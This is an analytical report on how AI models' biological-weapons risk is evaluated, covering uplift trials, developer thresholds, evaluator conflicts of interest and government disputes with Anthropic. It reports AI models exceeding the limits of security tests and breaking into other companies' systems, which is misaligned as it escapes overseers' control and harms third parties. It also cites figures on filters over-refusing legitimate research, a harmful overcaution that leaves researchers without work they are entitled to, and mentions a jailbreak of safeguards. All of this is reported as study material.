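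Earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work leave the question open. In one, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, using either an AI model or only the internet. Hong and colleagues say such studies are rare and have been very small (ten participants at most), short, or both.

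Most specialists had expected the Active Site trial to show a larger benefit from AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the results were known. The median forecast was a success rate of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists, who presumably knew the work best, were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent.

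The result changed the forecasters' estimates of the real danger only a little. They had also estimated the chance that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said the chance would be 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found 25 per cent success with AI and 5 per cent without. The forecasters disagreed widely in the first survey, where the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

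### How developers classify their models

A trial like Active Site's takes too long to guide the release of any one model. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a researcher who worked on it and wrote about it for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. Four leading models came out while the trial ran. A developer often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

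Developers instead use capability thresholds, which are preset levels of ability at which they promise stronger protections. When models scored below experts on biology questions, a developer could cite the scores to argue that its model was below the threshold. Once models outscored the experts, the same tests could no longer rule out the danger, but nobody had confirmed it either. Some developers responded with precautionary classification, which means adding the protections as if the model had crossed the threshold.

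In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that called for them. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), its tests included probing by experts, questions about laboratory work and a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that the planning trial found notable uplift, but they describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small, some with eight to ten participants.

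OpenAI expected to face the same decision soon. In June 2025 its executives said that coming models would probably reach the company's "High" level of biological risk (Fortune, 2025). The next month OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Newer models have gone further. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different scales, and *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises where several of their models were placed on those scales.

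| Model | Developer's judgment on biological risk | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Has CB-1 abilities; falls short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty" | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1, but not CB-2 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2, but "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | High | Marshall and colleagues |
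| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the critical level; precautionary protections added | Marshall and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Below the critical level but past an earlier alert threshold; precautionary protections added | Marshall and colleagues |

OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its latest restricted model, warns that models of this class have enough biological knowledge that someone could misuse them to make dangerous weapons. Anthropic developed its Fable models to offer similar abilities more widely.

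Anthropic has changed its wording on CB-1. It "treated" Mythos 5 and Opus 5 as having the CB-1 abilities, a precautionary wording, but "judged" that Mythos 5.1 has them. The change may only be a drafting choice. Taken literally, it means Anthropic now believes its model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon. No public laboratory trial has tested that belief.

The uncertainty is now about the higher threshold, CB-2. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet it placed the model below CB-2. Both can be true because CB-2 requires a model to replace rare experts, and a model could help such experts a great deal without replacing them. But readers who see only that the model did not cross the threshold would miss that Anthropic thinks it is already dangerous when capable actors use it without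 safeguards.

Much of the evidence for these judgments comes from written work, so evaluators have to decide how good a plan is without seeing anyone carry it out. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists three kinds of biological test: expert probing, two uplift trials (one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario) and automated tests.

Precaution also hinders legitimate researchers. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the legitimate tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

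The filters seem to react more to alarming words than to the biology. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40 per cent of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself declined only 4 per cent. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because published research can still be sensitive and the researchers had deliberately made the hazards hard to see. The researchers keep nearly all the tasks private, so outsiders cannot judge how fair the comparison was.

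Narrower filters might reduce mistaken refusals. Marshall and colleagues propose refusing a small set of the most dangerous topics to general users, letting verified researchers ask about a middle group, and answering everything else. METR's researcher argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, partly because early use gives them time to reduce mistaken refusals. That makes sense when a model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can adjust the filters later, but it does not work when anyone can download the model's files, because the developer cannot take them back.

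### From a test score to a real danger

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, the leading model scored 43.8 per cent and virologists answering in their own specialities scored 22.1 per cent, according to Chan and colleagues. Experts wrote the questions and described clearly what went wrong. A novice has to notice the problem, describe it properly and recognise a bad answer. Written questions also don't test whether someone can obtain materials, set up a laboratory or recover from a failed experiment.

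A small gain at each stage of a project can greatly raise the chance of finishing it. Suppose a project has five stages and someone has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each. Their chance of finishing is about 3 per cent. If a model raises the chance at every stage to 60 per cent, the chance of finishing rises to about 8 per cent, roughly two and a half times as high. But if the model makes four stages certain and leaves the fifth at 1 per cent, the person will still fail 99 times out of 100. In real projects, people can retry and the stages affect each other, but the example shows why an average score across stages is a poor guide to the whole project. Testers need to know which stage is the hardest and whether the model helps with it.

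Models may help more when somebody competent does the physical work. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 suggest improvements to a routine laboratory method over several rounds of experiments, and the model found a new way to make the method more efficient. The Active Site participants might not have recognised such a suggestion as useful or been able to carry it out.

A trial that finds no effect may also have been too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that gap. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 250 to 300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. METR's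 researcher says most of the cost of a trial is fixed and skilled staff are harder to find than money, so larger trials may be feasible.

The models in the trial are also more than a year old. Participants had four hours of training in using them, and people have since had much more practice. But participants had free use of a stocked laboratory, models with the safety filters off and simplified tasks that they did not have to combine into one project. A real attacker would have none of those advantages, though they might have more time, money or colleagues. The trial could therefore understate or overstate what an attacker could do, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

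The public record also leaves out whatever CAISI has found in classified tests. Officials are probably more likely to withhold a result that points to a specific danger than one that shows no sign of danger, so the published evidence may make the models look safer than they are. But classified tests can also have small samples and weak comparisons, and outsiders cannot check for either.

### The case that the risk is serious, and the case that it is overstated

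*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), argues that people rely too much on laboratory inexperience as a protection. They think a beginner can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years, but they say the simplest routes to harm don't require it. About 131,500 people received degrees in biology and related subjects in the United States in 2022, and thousands of students, including some still at school, enter a genetic engineering competition each year.

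The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But only about one in 15 of them completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, even with everything supplied. Basic skills may be hard to combine even when each is easy to learn.

The models have also improved since the trial. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis showing that current models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus from commercially made DNA. Anthropic has already reported five cases of possible misuse, in which scientists used Claude for research with a potential weapons use (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Even a very small chance of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people is worth a good deal of effort to reduce.

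The sceptics can point to several weak results. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. Both used models much weaker than today's. The later Active Site trial showed less uplift than specialists had predicted. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and confirmed in a laboratory. Many scientists think existing measures are enough, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (roughly, "The day AI creates bioweapons", 2026).

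The sceptics' case is strong for complete novices using 2025 models. It is weaker for 2026 models, because the notebook analysis suggests that wrong advice caused many of the failures and that newer models give better advice. It is weaker still for people with laboratory training, since the Active Site and Los Alamos studies recruited only people with little or no laboratory experience. METR's researcher wants work on studies of expert teams to begin now, but expects them to be considerably harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and tasks need more oversight the closer they come to real weapons work.

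## What conflicts of interest do AI developers have?

When the evidence leaves this much room for judgment, it matters that the developer does most of the judging. The company that hopes to sell a model decides what level of danger calls for stronger protections, then decides whether its own model has reached that level. It also controls most of what outsiders can check.

### Setting the threshold and applying it

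A developer could set a capability threshold too high, word it so loosely that no result clearly crosses it, or move it when a model gets close. Most published thresholds are loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These frameworks set out each company's thresholds and promised protections. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices already found in the 12 frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, so immature science probably explains only part of the low scores.

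Eight of the 12 scored 10 per cent or less for putting numbers on their thresholds. Companies typically refer to "meaningful uplift" without saying how much that is. If a model doubled a very low success rate, a company could therefore call the gain meaningful or dismiss it as tiny. Some companies do define the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI's definition is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, while xAI's starts at 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Neither company says what probability of such an event it would accept.

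Anthropic and OpenAI also allowed themselves to consider rivals' conduct. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, because doing so would add little to the overall risk. This is reasonable for one company, since refusing a question does little good if a competitor's model will answer it. But if every developer follows the same rule, the least careful one can cause all the others to weaken their safeguards.

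Companies can rewrite their frameworks too. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August it had dropped that commitment and said only that it "may" show vetted outside teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, it published its reasons at length, so outsiders can at least dispute them, but Anthropic still made the decision itself.

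Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 without proof that their models required it. These decisions, the best known in biology, count against the crudest suspicion, that a company will always find its own model below the threshold. Anthropic's less certain judgment that Mythos 5 fell below CB-2, its higher threshold, is harder to assess because the public can't check whether an evaluator with no stake in the result would have agreed.

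The industry defends these frameworks by saying that they deal with something new. Stelling and colleagues quote the Frontier Model Forum on how hard it is to prepare for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged, and they accept that some flexibility may be sensible. Some companies also have internal checks. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. Executives can decide without it, but the board can reverse their decision. There is also reason to treat the low marks with some caution, because Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments rather than conduct, and one member of the team had led the work on the benchmark they used.

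### Controlling what outsiders see and publish

An outside evaluator can test only what the developer provides. If the developer provides a model with all its safeguards on and allows only a few days for testing, even an honest evaluator may find little.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how outsiders were testing leading models at the end of 2025. Most testers had the same access as any customer. The few who saw a model early rarely got it more than a few weeks before launch, and some had only days. Developers sometimes updated a model during a test or, when their servers were overloaded, substituted a weaker version without telling the testers. Haste could explain all of this, but testers learn less whether or not the developer intended it.

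Most outside evaluations have also not given evaluators access to a developer's live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Without this access, an evaluator might measure how often a filter catches dangerous requests but would struggle to find out whether anyone at the company follows up.

Contracts between developers and evaluators are usually confidential, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts. Evaluators must get OpenAI's written approval before they publish. While a model is unreleased, its outputs and anything the evaluators discover by using it count as OpenAI's confidential information, and so do the terms of the contract. Under these terms, an evaluator who found a serious biological risk the week before a launch could tell OpenAI but could not warn the public without its permission.

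OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such reviews. But the excerpts do not limit its approval to those two grounds. There appears to be no public case of OpenAI blocking a biological finding, though an evaluator bound by these terms might not be free to describe one.

Developers have good reasons for some of this control. A careless report on biology could help an attacker, and a leaked model could do more harm than a late report. OpenAI has given biosecurity testers models both with and without safeguards. Before it released gpt-oss, an open model (one whose files anyone can download), OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that someone could do by retraining the model. Outside reviewers examined the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed its procedure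 in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their advice. But the reviewers were commenting on experiments that OpenAI had run, and few people outside the largest companies had the equipment to repeat them.

Few developers promise outside checking in advance. Stelling and colleagues gave these marks for written commitments (G42 is a company in the United Arab Emirates):

| Commitment | Highest scores | Details |
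|---|---|---|
| Outsiders repeat the capability tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | At the developer's discretion |
| Outsiders repeat the safeguard tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | The other ten scored 10% or less |
| Outsiders verify that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | OpenAI 25%, G42 25% | At the developer's discretion |
| Outsiders audit the company | G42 90%, Anthropic 75% | Anthropic's audits cover whether it followed its procedures, not whether they worked |
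| The developer does not interfere with outside findings | None | All 12 scored 0% |

Unless a developer promises not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, readers of a favourable report cannot know whether an unfavourable one would have been published, even if the developer behaves well.

Developers do not always disclose who tested their models. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI named its testers, but another developer preferred not to name the organisations it had used. Researchers can avoid contracts with developers by testing the public version of a model, but according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), they then risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

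### Paying evaluators or giving them free access

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside evaluators with money or free use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results. That policy rules out paying for a particular answer, but an evaluator may still hope for more work.

Even evaluators that developers don't pay need access to the next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this puts them under implicit pressure to avoid findings that could end that access. They estimate that only a few hundred people at specialist nonprofits and government institutes test the safety of leading models full-time. Since only a handful of companies build those models, an evaluator that loses access to one company's models loses a large share of what it can test. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, so they know these pressures first-hand, but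 their employers would also benefit from the stronger auditing they propose.

METR's arrangements show how hard it is to become fully independent. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no longer takes donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses a significant amount of free model access that the companies provide, and it needs their cooperation to see unreleased models. Barnes, its founder, wrote in an earlier fundraising post that the group was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, METR would accept donations from AI company employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

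The funding of biosecurity testing can be difficult to trace. Major developers use ABC-Bench, SecureBio's set of tests for AI agents, when they report on their own models. Liu and colleagues thank two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, along with "additional collaborator organizations". Readers cannot tell whether those organisations have ties to AI companies. AI companies help fund the UK AI Biosecurity Lab, which gives the British government its own conflict of interest.

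The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the Active Site trial, whose main result was fairly reassuring for developers. Staff judged the samples blind, so a sponsor would have had trouble influencing that result. A sponsor could more easily influence which studies get funded.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a concern that evaluators who depend on developers will favour fast, numerical tests over slower investigations. In biology, that would mean more question sets and fewer laboratory trials. This could make models look more dangerous than they are, because models have done better at answering questions than at helping novices in the laboratory.

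Financial auditing shows the risk of evaluators depending on the companies they evaluate. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. A severe audit would have put both payments at risk. No comparable case seems to have come to light among AI evaluators, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a softened report can look just like an honest report of a mild problem.

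### Reasons to report low risk and reasons to report high risk

Just before a launch, a developer usually benefits from finding that the risk is low. A worrying result can delay the release and require expensive safeguards, and stricter filters annoy biologists with legitimate questions. The people judging the result may also have spent months working on the model.

A developer can also gain from reporting high risk. A model that could help someone make a weapon must be very capable, and customers and investors pay for capability. A drug company reading Anthropic's warning about the misuse of models like Mythos 5.2 would also learn that these models are very capable in biology.

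Warnings can lead to rules that are easier for large companies to meet than for small ones. In August 2026 the White House agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies, and decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. Smaller developers and those that release open models worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models.

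But the framework also burdens the leading companies. They can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and during that time their own employees would reportedly have limited access to it. Open models appear to be outside the framework, and some observers told Nolan that this could help companies trying to catch up. If the leaders hoped their warnings would lead to rules that hold back smaller rivals, they have at best partly succeeded.

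There appears to be no public evidence that a developer has exaggerated a biological finding to sell a model or influence a law. Caution can also lose developers users, because researchers whose legitimate requests are often refused may take their work elsewhere. Still, a company could gain more from the publicity than it loses when some biologists leave, so the loss does not prove that the company is acting without self-interest.

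These opposing incentives make it harder for readers to correct for bias in developers' statements. If developers gained only from reporting low risk, readers could assume that the true risk was somewhat higher than reported. But a company has most reason to reassure people about the model it is about to sell and to alarm them about future models or a rival's open model. It can serve both interests by concluding that its model would be dangerous without safeguards but is safe with them. Anthropic's position on Mythos 5 is close to this, and it may well be correct. But because that conclusion suits a developer so well, outsiders need to check the safeguards at least as carefully as the capabilities.

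### The case for trusting developers

Developers have strong reasons to assess biological risk accurately. A company whose model helped cause an outbreak might not survive. The damage could also spread to the whole AI industry, so each developer has an interest in the others' safety as well as its own. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a Chinese company that sold contaminated baby formula in 2008. Thousands of babies went to hospital, and consumers distrusted Chinese milk for at least a decade.

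State laws put some pressure on developers. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's rules on frameworks.

Rivals and employees also scrutinize AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and a competitor's researchers have the skill to find flaws and a commercial reason to look for them. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

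Developers can also point out that many outside evaluators choose their own methods, as in assessments the Frontier Model Forum describes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design such tests. OpenAI has worked with many evaluators and probably has useful advice, but by giving it, the company helps shape the standards for testing its own models.

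Developers have published findings that embarrassed them, which is the best evidence in their favour. Anthropic reported possible misuse of Claude by scientists, and judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found its models acting beyond the intended limits of computer security tests. Meta and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing.

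These incentives are real but uneven. A $1 million fine is less than some AI companies offer to pay a single researcher, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. The law might also discourage precise promises, because vague ones are harder to break. Reputation protects the public only if people find out what went wrong, and fear of bad publicity can also lead a company to hide a problem. Boeing also had a reputation to protect, but Brundage and colleagues describe how commercial pressure overrode safety concerns before the 737 MAX crashes, under a system that relied too much on the company to certify itself.

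The disclosures of 2026 are also weaker evidence than they appear, because some of the incidents affected other companies, which could have disclosed them. A worrying result from an uplift study has no outside victim to disclose it, so the developer could more easily keep it private.

### How sponsorship affects drug trials

Nobody has measured how much a developer's involvement changes the results of biosecurity evaluations, but medical researchers have studied the same problem in their field for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

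Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, with a 95 per cent range of 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 company-sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

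Poor methods did not seem to explain the difference. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The bias may come from choices that those checks miss, such as what to compare the product with. Companies may also fund trials mainly when they already expect a product to succeed, in which case some of the difference would not be bias.

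Interpretation seems to be part of the problem. In sponsored studies, the conclusions matched the results less often than in other studies. Another Cochrane review, of articles that summarise earlier research, found that those with financial conflicts of interest reached favourable conclusions about twice as often as those without, but found no evidence that their results differed.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 per cent of the trials funded only by companies and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding.

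AI developers make many of the same choices as drug companies. They pick the tests, often pay for them, and interpret the results. The medical evidence suggests that outsiders should look closely at which tests a developer chose and how it described the results, even when the tests were well run. For example, given the same data from a small uplift trial, one company could accurately report that it found no significant uplift and another that it could not rule out a large one.

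The size of the effect in medicine is a poor guide to its size in AI. Cochrane's clearest result concerns whether a product works, whereas a biosecurity evaluation tests for harm. Cochrane had only four papers on harms, and their ratio of 1.37 had a range of 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to show whether sponsorship made any difference. An AI developer might also gain from finding that its product is dangerous, which a drug company rarely does. Drug regulators can demand a company's data and refuse to approve its product, while government testing of AI models in the United States and Britain is voluntary, so a biased result in AI is more likely to go unnoticed.

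## What conflicts of interest do governments have?

Government testers do not sell AI models, so they lack a developer's most obvious reason to find that a model is safe. But their governments still have a large stake in the result. Ministers want their own country's AI companies to do well, and military and intelligence staff use the same models that the testers examine. The testers also need the companies' cooperation to see a new model before its release.

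### Promoting an industry while measuring its risks

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. Besides testing models, CAISI has to act as the industry's main contact in government and guard American technology against foreign regulation. If it found that a leading American model could help someone with basic training make a biological weapon, a foreign regulator could cite the finding as a reason to restrict the model, and CAISI might then have to argue against the restriction.

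Doing both jobs probably helps CAISI get access to unreleased models, because companies will hand them over more readily to an office they see as an ally than to one that can fine them. When NIST announced the May 2026 agreements, Chris Fall, then the centre's director, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding these models, and his staff may well have worked to that standard. But CAISI had just renegotiated its older agreements to fit directives from the commerce secretary, a political appointee. A secretary who can have the agreements rewritten can probably also influence which dangers the centre looks for and what it does with the results.

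There appears to be no public evidence that anyone has softened a biological finding to help the industry. But outsiders have little to check, because the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on what leading models can do.

The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In the mid-1970s, Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to a separate agency. CAISI's conflict is milder because it does not regulate anyone, but it is also less independent than a regulator would be.

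Britain also has an industry to promote. British technology start-ups raised more than $14.5 billion in the first part of 2026, more than those in all other major European markets combined, according to an August 2026 article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The article treats this boom as adding to UK AISI's credibility. The boom also gives ministers more to lose if AI companies come to see Britain as a difficult place to work. In May 2026, Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, was also advising the prime minister on AI, according to The New York Times. This arrangement brings technical knowledge to the government's decisions, but it also places a senior official from the testing institute close to the government's economic plans.

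National interest could also affect how testers describe foreign models. If CAISI tested an American and a Chinese model that were equally good at biology, it might conclude that safeguards make the American model's risk manageable, while the Chinese model threatens national security. Both conclusions could be right, for example if anyone can download the Chinese model and remove its safeguards. But a government competing with China has a reason to prefer those conclusions, so readers would need to know that the testers used the same questions and put equal effort into testing each model.

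Rivalry between states may also affect who gets to test models. Conner asks in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the unpublished framework that the White House agreed with developers stops them from sharing models with other governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to an American model even when the company is willing to provide it. Nobody has shown that such a restriction explains Anthropic's refusal to let the institute test Mythos 5.1. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, told CEPA that the British-American partnership is "very robust", but CEPA's article describes governments around the world as unwilling to depend on classified American assessments.

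### The National Security Agency as customer and judge

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. Under Executive Order 14409, its director helps set the classified standard for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", and then makes the final decision on each model. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that giving one official both jobs leaves "no outside validation", because nobody else with the right technical expertise is in a position to catch a mistake.

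An error in the standard could easily go unnoticed. If the NSA chose a test that was too easy, ordinary models would cross the threshold. A dangerous model would stay below it if the test missed an important ability. Because the NSA would also apply the test, it would see the result it expected. A second group of testers with its own methods might find the error.

The NSA also uses these models. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, June 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to break into computer systems and had about half a dozen of the company's engineers working inside it. An agency in that position benefits from deciding that a model is covered, because the government can then ask to see the model before the developer releases it to selected partners. But it may also not want to delay a tool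 that its own staff are waiting for. These interests conflict, so it is hard to say which way they would bias a decision, if at all.

The classified standard covers computer security, so the criticism applies to biology only indirectly. The government's interest as a customer is probably also weaker in biology. An intelligence agency may want a model that is good at attacking computers, but the United States has renounced biological weapons and its agencies want biological models for defence. The order could still affect biosecurity testing, because a model that is dangerous in biology but unremarkable at hacking might never enter the review.

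There are good reasons to keep this work inside the NSA. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test, and a hostile state could learn from it what American officials fear most. The agency also has experts who know how real attacks work. The Federation accepts that cleared federal agencies should keep the final decision, but proposes adding outside assessors who do not depend on developers for money.

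### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Within a few months in 2026, the American government bought Anthropic's models, tested them and fought the company in court. The dispute was about weapons and surveillance rather than biology, but it shows how hard it can be to interpret a government's findings about a company it is fighting.

Anthropic did not let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon called on the company to drop those limits by a deadline in late February. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

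Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic in the military's classified systems. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections, but it later had to amend its agreements. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

The Pentagon needed months to stop using the models it had called a security risk. In mid-March its chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic products then supporting operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Claude was built into several systems, including Maven, a Palantir platform that sorts and analyses intelligence. This made the Pentagon miss its end-of-August target for removing Claude,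 as 정 reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026) (roughly, "Pentagon and Anthropic clash; Claude expelled"). By early October it had moved to other models, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

CAISI seems to have kept working with Anthropic during this time. The Defense Department was a founding member of the TRAINS Taskforce, whose specialists can take part in CAISI's tests. The department could therefore have helped evaluate Anthropic's models while it was in court with the company, although there is no public sign that it tried to influence a result.

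Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and within days the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, ordered limits on both. Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026). The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", and that the company believed the reason was a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic took both models offline to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

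The White House's limits also hurt the government's own users. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). About two weeks after the original order, the administration let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms again, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

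The order surprised analysts, and some people suspected a grudge. Combs (2026) asked in a headline, *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* The official explanation is plausible, because a way past the safeguards of such a capable model would be a good reason to act no matter who had made it. But by then UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. To tell whether the order was a security decision or a punishment, outsiders would need to know how serious this weakness was and how officials had treated similar ones in rivals' models. That would require the kind of detailed public report that CAISI has reportedly stopped issuing.

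Judges have disagreed about the Pentagon's motives. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. She found that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no clear basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, explains that the order still let the Pentagon reject Anthropic's terms and stop buying Claude. Lin held only that the government could not use its other powers to punish the company for insisting on those terms.

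In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This is the government's best argument, since any army would worry about a tool that might stop working during an operation.

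In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Morse expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The September ruling could make military contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

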